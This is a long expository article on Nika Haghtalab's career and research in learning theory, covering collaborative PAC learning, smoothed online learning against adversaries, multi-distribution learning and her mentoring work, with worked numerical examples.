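# Nika Haghtalab: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to UC Berkeley

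## Doctoral training at Carnegie Mellon, 2013–2018

Nika Haghtalab is a computer scientist who works on the overlap between machine learning theory and economics. She is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the *Alumni* page of Ariel Procaccia, one of her two doctoral advisers. She studies what a learning algorithm can guarantee when its data come from many groups, from people with a stake in the outcome, or from an opponent who picks the data to cause errors.

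### Concepts from learning theory

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease from a single blood measurement, and patients have the disease exactly when the measurement exceeds an unknown cutoff. Each possible cutoff is a candidate rule. The hospital has records of past patients, a random sample of the population it serves, and sets its cutoff at the lowest measurement recorded for a sick patient. This rule never flags a healthy patient, and it misses only sick patients whose measurements lie between the true cutoff and the chosen one.

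If the hospital will tolerate mistakes on 5% of patients, 90 records are enough to meet that limit with 99% confidence, however the measurements are spread over the population. To see why, consider the band of measurements just above the true cutoff that contains 5% of the population. If at least one record falls in that band, the chosen cutoff does too, and the error is at most 5%. The chance that m records all miss the band is 0.95 to the power m, which drops below 1% at m = 90.

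This is a guarantee in the PAC model ("probably approximately correct"), which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced. A PAC learner sees random examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule with error at most ε. In the hospital's case, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

Richer sets of rules need more data. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have d = 1, because some cutoff can label a single patient either sick or healthy, but given two patients, no cutoff labels the one with the lower measurement sick and the other healthy. Rules of the form "sick if the measurement lies between two values" have d = 2. When one of the candidate rules is perfect, a sample of order (1/ε)(d ln(1/ε)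 + ln(1/δ)) is enough, so halving the tolerated error roughly doubles the data needed, while increasing confidence requires little extra data.

Online learning drops the assumption of a random sample. Patients now arrive one at a time, in any order, and the hospital must predict each diagnosis before it comes back. Since some sequences are hard for every rule, theorists measure the learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule chosen in hindsight. If the hospital errs on 80 of 1,000 patients and the best fixed cutoff would have erred on 50, its regret is 30. A good online learner's average regret per patient shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows.

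Online learning can be far harder than PAC learning, even when the task is only to learn a cutoff. An adversary who knows the learner's method can place each new measurement between the highest healthy one and the lowest sick one so far, then choose the diagnosis the learner didn't predict. The learner gets every prediction wrong, even though a single cutoff fits the whole sequence. A learner that randomises still errs half the time on average. Some of Haghtalab's work after the doctorate starts from this gap between online and PAC learning.

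### Two advisers, two fields

Haghtalab earned a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's in 2013, both in computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, as Gkatzelis and Hartline (2017) record in *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2018*. She started her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2013, according to Procaccia's *Nika Haghtalab to join Cornell University* (2018), a notice of the faculty offer she accepted that June.

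Avrim Blum, a learning theorist, and Procaccia, who works on economics and computation, advised her jointly. She drew on Blum's field for the kind of guarantee described above, and on Procaccia's for the view that data come from people and organisations who have their own preferences and respond to what an algorithm does. The CSAuthors bibliography *Nika Haghtalab* lists her papers from those years by title, including work on learning from noisy labels, matching markets and clustering. The title of a 2018 paper, "Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning", refers to both fields.

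Security games brought them together early. In such a game, a defender commits to a patrol schedule, and an attacker who knows the schedule strikes wherever the expected payoff is highest. To compute the best schedule, the defender has to know what the attacker values. Defenders seldom know this, as Gkatzelis and Hartline's profile of Haghtalab notes, but they can infer it from the attacks. Suppose one patrol guards two piers, and a caught attacker gains nothing. If the attacker strikes pier B until the patrol spends 75% of its time there, and then switches to pier A, the two piers must be equally attractive at that point. A quarter of B's value then equals three quarters of A's, so B is worth three times as much to the attacker. Haghtalab published four papers on security games between 2014 and 2016. One of them, "Commitment Without Regrets" (2015), treats the defender's problem as online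 learning.

She took a similar approach to auctions. A seller can tune an auction on records of past bids, but past sales change what buyers want. A customer who has just bought a year's supply of razor blades will pay less for blades next month, and perhaps more for shaving cream. Stanford's *Nika Haghtalab* (2017), a page with her poster abstract, describes algorithms that adapt to such changes while reusing, with little overhead, existing tools built for historical data. A seller who already has software that finds the best auction for a fixed set of records therefore doesn't have to write a new optimiser for when buyers' demand changes.

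Two company fellowships supported Haghtalab's doctorate. She won an IBM fellowship for 2015–16 with a statement titled "Learning Theory for Societal Good", and a Microsoft Research fellowship for 2016–18. Procaccia announced them in *Nika Haghtalab wins an IBM PhD fellowship* (2015) and *Nika Haghtalab wins an MSR PhD fellowship* (2016). She interned at Microsoft Research in Redmond in summer 2015 and in New York in summer 2016, and visited Stanford in spring 2017 as a guest of Tim Roughgarden, a theorist of algorithms and games.

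### The thesis

In August 2017 the working title of her thesis was "Foundations of Social and Economic Learning and Optimization". The final title was "Foundation of Machine Learning, by the People, for the People". She explains the slogan in the Stanford abstract, where she says that classical theory judges a learning algorithm only by its output and ignores its effect on the people who supply the data or use the result. When people and organisations interact with the algorithm, their limits, aims and behaviour change the learning task, and she wanted a theory that accounts for them "at every step of the way".

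Georgia Tech's abstract for *Machine learning by the people, for the people*, a talk she gave in 2017, during the last year of her doctorate, groups her work under this idea into three lines of research. The first is learning good policies in games by interacting with the other players, without an accurate model of their behaviour in advance. Her work on security games and auctions fits here. The second is managing people's expertise and resources when they collect data, which fits her 2017 paper "Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd". The third is collaborative learning, in which several learners help one another to discover similar concepts. The connection between the three is fairly loose, since collaborating hospitals need not be strategic, but in each case the guarantee depends on who takes part.

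### Collaborative PAC learning

Haghtalab's work on collaborative learning is based on *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum et al., 2017), which she wrote with both advisers and Mingda Qiao, then at Tsinghua University. The paper considers k participants who want to learn the same underlying rule but draw their examples from different distributions. For example, k hospitals might want to predict the same disease, though their patient populations differ in racial or socio-economic make-up. Each hospital must end up with error at most ε on its own patients. The paper measures efficiency by overhead, the total number of examples from all participants divided by the number a single learner would need.

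If each of the k hospitals collects enough data to learn alone, the overhead is k. Fitting one rule to a single ordinary-sized sample from the mixture of all the populations takes less data, but it only makes the error small on average, and the error at one hospital can still be large. With 1,000 hospitals, a rule whose average error is 0.05% could be perfect at 999 of them and wrong about half the patients at the last. In the blood-test example, this happens when very few patients overall have readings near the cutoff and one hospital sees almost only those patients. Reducing the average error to ε/k would keep the error at every hospital to at most ε, but the data needed grow in proportion to 1/ε, so the overhead would again be a factor of k.

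Blum and colleagues escaped the factor by choosing whom to sample from as they went along. Their simpler algorithm allows each participant a rule of its own. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a sample from an equal mixture of the participants who still lack a rule, large enough to guarantee error at most ε/4 on that mixture, and fit a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample.
2. Draw a small fresh test sample from each of these participants, and pass those on whose test sample the rule errs at most 3ε/4 of the time.
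3. Give the rule to everyone who passes, remove them, and start again with the rest.

This works because, if the average error is at most ε/4, no more than half of the participants can have an error above ε/2. The test samples are large enough that, with high probability, everyone with error up to ε/2 passes and nobody with error above ε does. So each round serves at least half of those who remain, and 1,000 participants need at most ten rounds. Each round needs about as much data as one ordinary learning task, so the overhead is of order ln k. Because the tests also use data, this holds only if k is no larger than the order of d, the VC dimension. With a very simple set of rules and a great many participants, testing everyone would use most of the data.

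Hospitals may well have to use one common rule, however, which requires a change to the algorithm. A majority vote of the first algorithm's rules would not be enough, because a hospital that passed in the first round has supplied no data since, so nine of the ten rules may be bad for its patients. The second algorithm therefore keeps every participant in every round. It counts how many of the rules so far have done badly for each participant and groups participants with the same count. In every round it samples from each group and fits one rule to all the samples, which ensures that the new rule does badly for at most an eighth of any group. Few participants can then accumulate many bad rules. After a number of rounds of order ln k, at least 60% of the rules have error at most ε/6 for each participant, and the algorithm outputs the majority vote of all the rules.

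The vote works because the majority is wrong about a patient only when at least half of all the rules are wrong. At most 40% of the rules are bad, so at least another 10% must come from the good ones, which is a sixth of the good rules when these make up 60%. Such errors can affect at most six times ε/6 of the patients, which is ε. The overhead is of order ln² k, again for k up to the order of d, because each of the roughly ln k rounds may have to sample from roughly ln k groups.

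For k = 1,000, ln k is about 7 and ln² k about 48, compared with 1,000 for learning separately. These figures ignore constants, which matter a great deal for the shared rule. Ten rounds of the personalised algorithm, at accuracy ε/4, use around 40 single-learner samples plus the tests, still far fewer than learning separately. The published settings for the shared rule use 130 rounds at accuracy ε/96 when k = 1,000, or more than 12,000 single-learner samples, many more than the hospitals would use by working alone. The theorem describes how the number of samples grows as participants join, but reducing the total at this size would require tighter settings than those in the proof.

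No algorithm can do much better in its dependence on k. Blum and colleagues constructed cases, with VC dimension k, in which any method needs a total of order k ln(k/δ)/ε examples. Roughly, the logarithm arises because all k participants must succeed at once, so the chance of failure for each must be closer to δ/k than δ. Blum and colleagues also showed that an overhead of order k is unavoidable if the data must be good enough to estimate the error of every candidate rule for every participant. Their shared-rule algorithm avoids this overhead because it doesn't need such estimates and because a majority vote may lie outside the original set of rules.

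That left a gap between ln k and ln² k for the shared rule, which closed within a year. In *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) reduced the overhead to order ln k and proved that this much is unavoidable when k is at most polynomial in the VC dimension. Their algorithm also outperformed the original in experiments on real-world datasets. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018) also studied the problem in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*.

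The more restrictive assumption is that a single rule fits everyone. The main theorems require a rule that is perfect for every participant, and the extension in the 2017 paper still requires one with a small error for each. If two hospitals need different cutoffs, no sampling method can produce a shared rule that works for both. The goal in multi-distribution learning, the later form of the problem, is instead to find the rule with the lowest error on the population it serves worst.

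### Dissertation awards and a prize in robotics

The thesis won Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science Distinguished Dissertation Award, given each year for the school's best doctoral thesis, as Procaccia reported in *Nika Haghtalab wins the SCS Distinguished Dissertation Award* (2018). SIGecom, the economics and computation group of the Association for Computing Machinery, also gave it an honourable mention in 2018, when Yannai Gonczarowski of the Hebrew University won the group's award, according to SIGecom's *Doctoral Dissertation Award* page.

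Earlier in 2018, "The Provable Virtue of Laziness in Motion Planning" won the best paper award at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), out of 209 submissions, according to Procaccia's *ICAPS-18 best paper* (2018). A robot planning a movement often works with a roadmap, a network of possible positions joined by short motions. Checking whether each motion would hit an obstacle is slow compared with finding a short route through the network. "Lazy" planners therefore assume that every unchecked motion is safe, find the shortest route, check motions along it, and look for a new route whenever one is blocked.

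In *The Provable Virtue of Laziness in Motion Planning*, Haghtalab, Mackenzie and colleagues counted the checks a planner needs, much as learning theorists count examples. They assumed that each motion is free of obstacles with probability at least p, independently of the others. Under this assumption, lazy planners do not always make the fewest checks on average. The researchers built a network in which first checking a few motions off the shortest route shows which region to explore, and so saves checks on average. But for a network with n positions, a lazy planner that chooses its checks suitably needs only on the order of n/p of them, with high probability, and on some networks every correct planner needs that many. With 1,000 positions, a direct motion between every pair and p = 1/2, that is about 2,000 checks, ignoring constants, out of nearly 500,000 possible motions.

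## Microsoft Research, Cornell and the move to Berkeley, 2018–2021

According to Procaccia, the Cornell post that Haghtalab accepted in June 2018 started in fall 2019. She was an assistant professor there in 2019–2020 before she joined Berkeley, according to a biography in Columbia IEOR's 2022 talk announcement, *Multi-distribution learning, for robustness, fairness, and collaboration*. She probably spent the year between Carnegie Mellon and Cornell as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England, though this appears in neither Procaccia's notice nor the Columbia biography.

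Judging by the addresses on her papers, Haghtalab moved to Berkeley between 19 June 2020 and 20 August 2021. She gave a Cornell address in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) and a Berkeley address in its sequel, *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021). Tim Roughgarden, her former host at Stanford, was by then at Columbia. Abhishek Shetty's address changed from Cornell to Berkeley along with hers. The two papers are her main research from these years and deal with the gap between online and PAC learning.

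### The smoothed adversary

In the blood-test example, each new patient halves the gap between the highest healthy reading and the lowest sick one, so the adversary needs ever finer measurements to keep defeating every online learner. After 30 patients, the gap is about a billionth of its original width, and the adversary needs readings accurate to nine decimal places, which no blood test provides. On a continuous scale, however, the adversary can mathematically continue forever. Over 1,000 patients, a learner that guesses at random has a regret of about 500.

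Theorists measure this weakness with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes in a row that an adversary can force while some candidate rule still fits every answer. For cutoff rules on a scale with n possible readings, it is log₂ n, or about 10 when n is 1,000. On a continuous scale it is infinite, even though the VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced in 2001, sets aside such contrived cases without assuming that data are entirely random. A standard example is the simplex method for linear programming, which runs quickly in practice but takes exponential time on a few carefully built inputs. Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose any input and then assumed that it undergoes a slight random perturbation.

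Haghtalab and colleagues limited the online adversary in a similar way. In each round the adversary keeps full control of the diagnosis but chooses only a distribution for the measurement, which is then drawn at random. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times the uniform density at any point. At σ = 1 the distribution must be uniform over the whole scale, and as σ approaches 0 the setting approaches the worst case. At σ = 0.01 the distribution must be spread over at least 1% of the scale.

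This is enough to protect a learner of cutoffs. After seven halvings, the gap is narrower than 1% of the scale, and the adversary can no longer be sure of placing a measurement inside it. After ten, the next measurement has at most about a 10% chance of falling inside, and each one that does lets the learner shrink the gap further.

### From cutoffs to other rules

That argument works only if some cutoff is always right. To allow for noisy diagnoses and richer rules, Haghtalab and colleagues used Hedge, a standard online algorithm that keeps a weight on each candidate rule and lowers it after a mistake. With N rules, its regret is of order √(T ln N) over T rounds. There are infinitely many cutoffs, so the learner runs Hedge on a fine grid of them. Any cutoff disagrees with its nearest neighbour on the grid only in a narrow strip. If the strip covers a fraction ε of the scale, a smoothed adversary's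 next point falls in it with probability at most ε/σ, whereas an unrestricted adversary could choose a point in it every time. For a set of rules with VC dimension d, a list of at most (41/ε)^d rules can serve as the grid.

The ε/σ limit applies to any one strip fixed in advance, but the learner competes with the best cutoff in hindsight, so every strip must stay nearly empty at once. If the adversary fixes all the distributions beforehand, the draws are independent and the usual VC arguments work. Haghtalab had already proved a regret bound of order √(dT ln(T/σ)) for this case in 2018.

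An adaptive adversary, who sees the earlier measurements and predictions before choosing the next distribution, is harder to handle. The usual proof works by swapping individual patients between the sample and a second, imagined one. It fails here because swapping an early patient changes which patients could have come later.

In 2020 the researchers got around this by placing each rule between two others that disagree on only a small part of the scale, one that flags at least as many patients and one that flags no more. Regret then depends on how many pairs are needed. For many common rules, such as those that separate sick from healthy patients by a flat boundary in several measurements, this gives a bound of order √(dT ln(1/σ)), ignoring smaller factors. But some sets of rules with a small VC dimension need infinitely many pairs, so it remained open whether a finite VC dimension was enough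 against an adaptive adversary, a question Rakhlin and colleagues had raised in 2011.

The 2020 paper also covers differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely alter the probability of any output. Private learning and online learning are both impossible in the worst case for the same sets of rules, those with infinite Littlestone dimension. If a smooth distribution could have produced nearly the same error rates as the actual records, the researchers' method has an error of order ln^(3/8)(1/σ) · √(d/n) on n records, up to smaller factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible measurements.

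### The coupling argument

In 2021, Haghtalab and colleagues answered the open question by showing that a finite VC dimension is enough, even when the adversary adapts. Their proof uses a coupling, a way of generating two random processes together so that they can be compared. The coupling places the adversary's measurements inside a larger set of uniform ones.

Suppose the scale has 10,000 possible readings and σ is 0.01. In the simplest case, the adversary picks a set S of 100 readings and draws one of them at random. The same measurement can be generated in another way:

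1. Draw k readings uniformly from the whole scale, ignoring S.
2. If any of them fall in S, choose one of those at random as the patient's measurement.
3. If none do, draw the measurement directly from S.

Either way, every reading in S is equally likely, as the adversary intended. The last step is rarely needed. Each uniform reading misses S with probability 0.99, so all k miss with probability 0.99 to the power k. At k = 1,500, the chance that all k miss even once in 1,000 rounds is below 0.03%.

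For the next patient, the adversary can choose a new S based on everything seen so far, but the next 1,500 uniform readings don't depend on that choice or on the past. So after 1,000 rounds, the adversary's measurements almost certainly all appear among 1.5 million independent uniform readings, even if the measurements depend closely on one another. The same argument works for every smooth distribution, because drawing from one is equivalent to choosing a large enough S at random and then drawing uniformly from it.

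The learner does badly only if many readings land in the strip between some cutoff and its neighbour on the grid. Adding readings can't reduce the number in a strip, so a limit on that number for the 1.5 million uniform readings also holds for the adversary's 1,000. Because the uniform readings are independent, the usual VC arguments apply to them. The larger set requires a finer grid, but Hedge's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so the regret increases only slightly. The learner never draws the uniform readings, which exist only in the proof.

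The resulting regret is of order √(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)), up to smaller logarithmic factors. For T = 1,000, σ = 0.01 and d = 1, the first term is about 107 and the second about 12, compared with the 500 mistakes an unrestricted adversary can force. These figures ignore constants, but they show how the bound grows. An adversary who is 100 times more precise, with σ = 0.0001, raises the first term only to about 127. With 100,000 patients and σ = 0.01, the first term is about 1,270, or 1.3% of patients, while an unrestricted adversary can still force errors on half of them.

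The regret bound cannot be improved much. An adversary can divide the scale into 1/σ equal cells and draw each measurement uniformly from one cell. If every candidate rule treats all measurements in a cell alike, the noise within the cell doesn't help the learner, and the adversary is playing the worst-case game on 1/σ points. For some sets of rules, this forces regret of order √(Td ln(1/(dσ))), about 68 in the example.

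Haghtalab and colleagues applied the same coupling to a problem in the design of medical trials. Patients arrive one at a time, each with n recorded traits, and the trial must immediately assign each one to treatment or control while keeping the two groups balanced on every trait. An unrestricted adversary can force an imbalance of order √(T/n). Against a smoothed adversary, the researchers kept the imbalance to order ln²(nT/σ), provided the patients' traits vary equally in every direction. Without this condition, an adaptive smoothed adversary with a very small σ can still force the larger imbalance.

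The paper appeared at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science in 2021 and in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2024, according to Shetty's publications page.

### Limits and the problem of computation

The guarantee relies on noise that the adversary can't remove. Measurement error in a blood test could plausibly provide it, but a spammer controls every character of a message and can send the same message twice. The learner also has to know the distribution, uniform or otherwise, against which smoothness is measured.

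Hedge has low regret, but it can be impossible to run because it must maintain a weight for every rule on its list. With d = 10 and ε = 0.001, the upper bound on the list's length is about 10⁴⁶.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by reusing software for ordinary learning, much as Haghtalab had reused existing optimisers in her work on auctions. The method assumes an offline learner that takes a list of labelled examples and returns the rule with the fewest mistakes. In each round, the algorithm adds a random number of invented examples, with uniform measurements and random labels, to the real ones seen so far. It then calls the offline learner once and predicts with the rule it returns. The invented examples stand in for future patients, which is reasonable because the coupling shows that a smoothed adversary's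 draws resemble part of a uniform sample. The invented examples also keep the chosen rule from changing too much when one real example arrives. No efficient method of this kind can work in general against an unrestricted adversary.

The drawback is a regret bound of order √(dT/√σ), which grows much faster than the bound for Hedge as σ shrinks. With T = 1,000 and d = 1, it is about 100 at σ = 0.01, roughly the same as for Hedge. At σ = 0.0001 it is 316, compared with 127 for Hedge. At σ = 0.000001 it is 1,000, which is no guarantee for 1,000 patients, while the bound for Hedge is 144.

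Values of σ that small arise easily when each patient has many measurements. If there are 20, and the adversary can confine each to a tenth of its scale, σ is 10⁻²⁰. The efficient algorithm's bound is then uninformative until there are more than ten billion patients. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that part of this dependence on σ is unavoidable, since any algorithm with a running time well below √(d/σ) must sometimes have regret of order √(T√(d/σ)). Their algorithm matches this when d = 1.

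Adam Block, Yuval Dagan, Noah Golowich and Alexander Rakhlin independently found efficient algorithms for smoothed online learning in the same year, but their bound worsens faster as σ falls. Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty (2023) later extended the approach to forecasts in *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment*, which studies learners that give a probability for each outcome instead of a yes-or-no answer. The best achievable regret in this setting grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when the VC dimension is finite. They also gave an efficient algorithm that calls an existing maximum-likelihood estimator, and showed that its average regret shrinks towards zero under general conditions.

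### The Learning Theory Alliance

Haghtalab also founded the Learning Theory Alliance (LeT-All) with Surbhi Goel, now at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ellen Vitercik, now at Stanford. It is a mentoring and community group for learning theory researchers, and Blum is one of its five advisers.

The group held its first workshops in 2021. One took place online on 4–5 March, two weeks before the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference, and *The 32nd International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory* (2021) lists it as an affiliated event. The programme, *Mentorship Workshop* (2021), included advice on giving talks, structuring papers and writing reviews, and tables where participants could question senior researchers. In "talk dissections", a researcher gave a short talk and then reviewed it with a discussant, who pointed out what had worked and what hadn't. Mingda Qiao, Haghtalab's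 co-author on collaborative learning, was one of the presenters. Haghtalab moderated a question session with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

That summer's workshop at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) had separate tracks for students applying to graduate school and for researchers seeking academic jobs, according to COLT's *Workshops* page. Haghtalab spoke there and also sat on a careers panel run by Women in Machine Learning Theory.

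By June 2024 LeT-All had reached its sixth workshop, which Pike-Burke, Sharan and colleagues (2024) advertised as free, fully online and open to students with no research experience in the field. For the seventh, that November, Pike-Burke, Lykouris and colleagues (2024) announced discussions of "fast" and "slow" approaches to research and of working alone or with others in *Let-All's 7th Mentorship Workshop, Nov 13*. LeT-All's activity since then is less clear. ALT's *Surbhi Goel*, a speaker biography for the 2026 conference, describes it in the present tense as a mentorship initiative, but COLT's 2026 *Workshop Day* programme lists no LeT-All event.

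## Building a research group at Berkeley, since 2021

Haghtalab works in Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS). She was still an assistant professor in November 2022, when she gave the talk that Columbia IEOR announced. She has since become an associate professor, though Schmidt Sciences, which funds some of her work, still lists her earlier title in its profile of her.

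Her group also has ties to the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR). AIhub's *BAIR blog* describes the lab as having more than two dozen faculty and over a hundred graduate students in machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, planning and robotics. BAIR (2026) listed her student Kunhe Yang among that year's graduates. Another student, Eric Zhao, belonged to both BAIR and Berkeley's theory group.

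A smaller centre, CLIMB, is closer to her mix of subjects. It combines the theory of learning, inference and information with mathematics and microeconomics. In April 2024 it held a half-day meeting with CAMSE, a campus centre for mathematical economics, for researchers working across economics, machine learning and statistics. Haghtalab spoke on "Collaborative machine learning: optimization and incentives", according to the programme, CAMSE and CLIMB's *CAMSE-CLIMB Mini-Conference* (2024).

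### Learning as a game

The collaborative learning results from her doctorate held only if a single rule was right, or very nearly right, for every population. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao dropped that requirement in *On-Demand Sampling* (2022). Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, advised Zhao jointly with Haghtalab.

Suppose patients at hospital A have a disease when their blood reading is above 40, and patients at hospital B when it is above 60. At each hospital, 20% of patients have readings spread evenly between 40 and 60. A shared cutoff of 40 is perfect for A but wrong for 20% of patients at B. A cutoff of 50 is wrong for 10% at both, the lowest worst-case error of any shared cutoff. In multi-distribution learning, a rule's worst-case error must be within ε of this 10%. The hospitals could also be demographic groups, or the different places where a company plans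 to use a model. Researchers had studied these three cases separately, as collaboration, fairness and robustness.

Haghtalab and her co-authors treated the problem as a game in which a learner picks a rule, an adversary picks a hospital, and the adversary's payoff is the rule's error there. If the learner favours a cutoff of 40, the adversary picks B, whose patients push the learner towards a higher cutoff. If the learner goes too high, the adversary moves to A. Both players use Hedge, the weighting algorithm from the work on smoothed adversaries. When both have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain much by switching, so the learner's mix of rules has close to the lowest possible worst-case error.

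Neither player knows the true error rates, so both must estimate them from patient records. With k hospitals, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw one record from every hospital, and keep these k records as a test set for the next k steps.
2. At each step, choose a hospital at random according to the adversary's weights and draw one new record from it. Lower the weight of every rule that misdiagnoses this patient.
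3. At the same step, try the learner's current mix of rules on the test set, and raise the weight of hospitals whose test patient it tends to misdiagnose.
4. After k steps, draw a new test set and continue. At the end, output the average of the learner's mixes over all the steps.

The learner needs only one record per step, because one is enough to score every candidate rule. The adversary has to compare hospitals, so it needs a record from each of the k hospitals. If it drew k new records at every step, the amount of data needed for learning would grow by a factor of k. But the same test set works for whatever rules and weights the players choose, so the adversary keeps it for k steps and draws an average of one new record per step. The learner can't reuse its records this way, because each comes from a mix of hospitals that the adversary then changes.

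Reusing a test set makes the estimation errors at nearby steps depend on one another, which complicates the proof. Because this dependence stays within blocks of k steps, the researchers grouped the first steps of all the blocks together, then the second steps, and so on, and bounded each group separately. In 2023, Haghtalab and colleagues corrected a minor mistake in the lemma for this part of the proof, and the same final bound appears in later papers.

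For N candidate rules, the bound is of order (ln N + k ln(k/δ))/ε² records. Extra hospitals therefore add to the number of records an ordinary learning task needs instead of multiplying it. The ε² replaces the ε of the doctoral work because there may be no perfect rule, so halving the tolerated error quadruples the data needed. A single mistake is enough to reject a rule that should be perfect, but distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 11% takes thousands of records.

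The best earlier algorithm for this setting, by Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, needed more data by a factor of order ln k · ln(1/ε)/ε³ and guaranteed only about twice the best worst-case error. Haghtalab and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. Their algorithm seemed to beat a limit that Chen, Zhang and Zhou had published in 2018. Haghtalab and colleagues traced the conflict to a small error in the 2018 proof, which they checked with its authors. Finding the error reopened the question of whether a factor of ln k is unavoidable when the set of rules is rich and there are few populations.

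The main guarantee applies to a randomised rule, so two patients with the same reading could get different diagnoses. A majority vote removes the randomness but can double the error. In the two-hospital example, the guarantee becomes 20% plus ε, which is no better than using A's cutoff at both.

The researchers also adapted the method to neural networks. With fixed datasets, they imitated on-demand sampling by drawing more training examples from the groups on which the network performed worst. Group DRO, the standard method at the time, instead samples every group equally and gives those groups more weight in training.

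On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the new method reached 88.9% accuracy for the worst-served group, against 41.7% for Group DRO. The difference was smaller on Waterbirds, a set of bird images (86.4% against 76.9%), and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs (70.3% against 66.6%). Much of the advantage on CelebA came from the training settings. With strong regularisation, which keeps a network's weights small, Group DRO reached 86.7% and the new method 88.8%. The new method's main advantage was that it needed less tuning, though when the researchers stopped training early on MultiNLI, it reached only 43.1%, against 77.7% for Group DRO. BAIR (2022) hosts the code in its open repository.

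### The open problem for infinite sets of rules

Because the bound depends on ln N, it gives no guarantee for an infinite set of rules, such as all cutoffs on a continuous scale. The learner can instead use a finite grid, as in smoothed online learning, but the grid must be fine enough for every hospital's patients. If d is the VC dimension, building the grid takes on the order of d/ε records from each hospital, or dk/ε more records in total.

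In 2023, Haghtalab, Zhao and Pranjal Awasthi, a researcher at Google, presented an open problem at COLT titled *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. They asked whether on the order of (d + k)/ε² records are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also described an algorithm that needs no grid. It fits a new rule to the adversary's current mix of hospitals at every step, and each fit takes on the order of d/ε² records. Since there are roughly 1/ε² steps, the total includes a term of order d/ε⁴.

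The difficulty came from requiring all hospitals to share a rule. Awasthi and colleagues showed that the hoped-for amount of data is enough if each hospital can have its own. The usual proof for a shared rule bounds each player's regret separately, whatever the other player does. That approach fails here because some sequences of hospitals, even if fixed in advance, force the learner to use on the order of dk/ε² records to keep its average regret below ε. A successful proof had to use the fact that the adversary follows a known algorithm and can't choose an arbitrary sequence.

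Two independent solutions appeared in December 2023. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) also refitted the rule at every step, but reused old records. Their algorithm draws more records from a hospital only when the adversary's weight on it rises well above its previous peak. The total number of records therefore depends on the sum of the hospitals' peak weights. This sum could be as large as k if the adversary concentrated fully on each hospital in turn. The researchers tracked how Hedge moves the weights and showed that the sum stays within logarithmic factors of 1.

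Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, improved an algorithm by repeatedly using it to build a better one. Hedge needs fewer steps when the rule's error varies less across populations. Peng therefore started with a method whose data requirement grows as 1/ε⁴ and ran it at low accuracy to find rules without very large errors on any population. Using these rules inside a second game reduced the requirement to order 1/ε³. Repeating the procedure with the improved method reduces the exponent to 8/3, then to 5/2, and eventually as close to 2 as desired. The final method needs slightly more data than the other solution, and its computation can take exponential time.

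If a learner must fix its sample sizes in advance, it needs on the order of dk/ε² records. With d = 100 and k = 50, this is 5,000/ε², compared with 150/ε² for the best adaptive method. The table gives the totals for ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of data needed | Records for d = 100, k = 50, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes fixed in advance | dk/ε² | 2,000,000 |
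| Grid of rules (2022) | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 160,000 |
| New records at every refit (2023) | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16,020,000 |
| Reused records (December 2023) | (d + k)/ε² | 60,000 |

Refitting with new records needs the most data of these methods because it takes about 400 steps, far more than the number of hospitals. The last method uses about 3% of the data needed with fixed sample sizes, but the logarithmic factors in its guarantee could cancel much of that saving at this scale.

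Zhang and colleagues answered two further questions from the 2023 paper. Their algorithm reaches the bound using only existing software that finds the best rule for a given dataset, so restricting the learner to such software doesn't raise the order of the amount of data needed. They also proved that a learner who must output one deterministic rule from the original set can need on the order of dk/ε² records. A user who rules out both randomisation and voting can therefore lose the whole benefit of choosing samples adaptively. They did not settle the paper's other question, whether the term in d must include a factor of ln k.

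### How many rounds of sampling

Adaptive sampling saves data but can take time, because the learner has to examine one batch before requesting the next. The 2022 algorithm may wait for new data at nearly every step. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, by Haghtalab, Omar Montasser and Mingda Qiao, examines how many rounds of sampling are necessary. It appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Montasser is at Yale, and Qiao, who worked on the original collaborative learning paper, is now at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

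When one rule is perfect for every population, a few rounds give most of the benefit. With r rounds, the data needed are on the order of d·k^(2/r)/ε, plus a smaller amount for testing, again ignoring logarithms. The algorithm resembles the one from 2017. After each round it gives more weight to the hospitals where the latest rule did badly, and at the end it takes a majority vote of the rules. A more elaborate version reduces the overhead from k to about √k in only three rounds, or from 1,000 to about 32 for a thousand hospitals. Reducing the overhead to a logarithmic factor takes on the order of ln k rounds.

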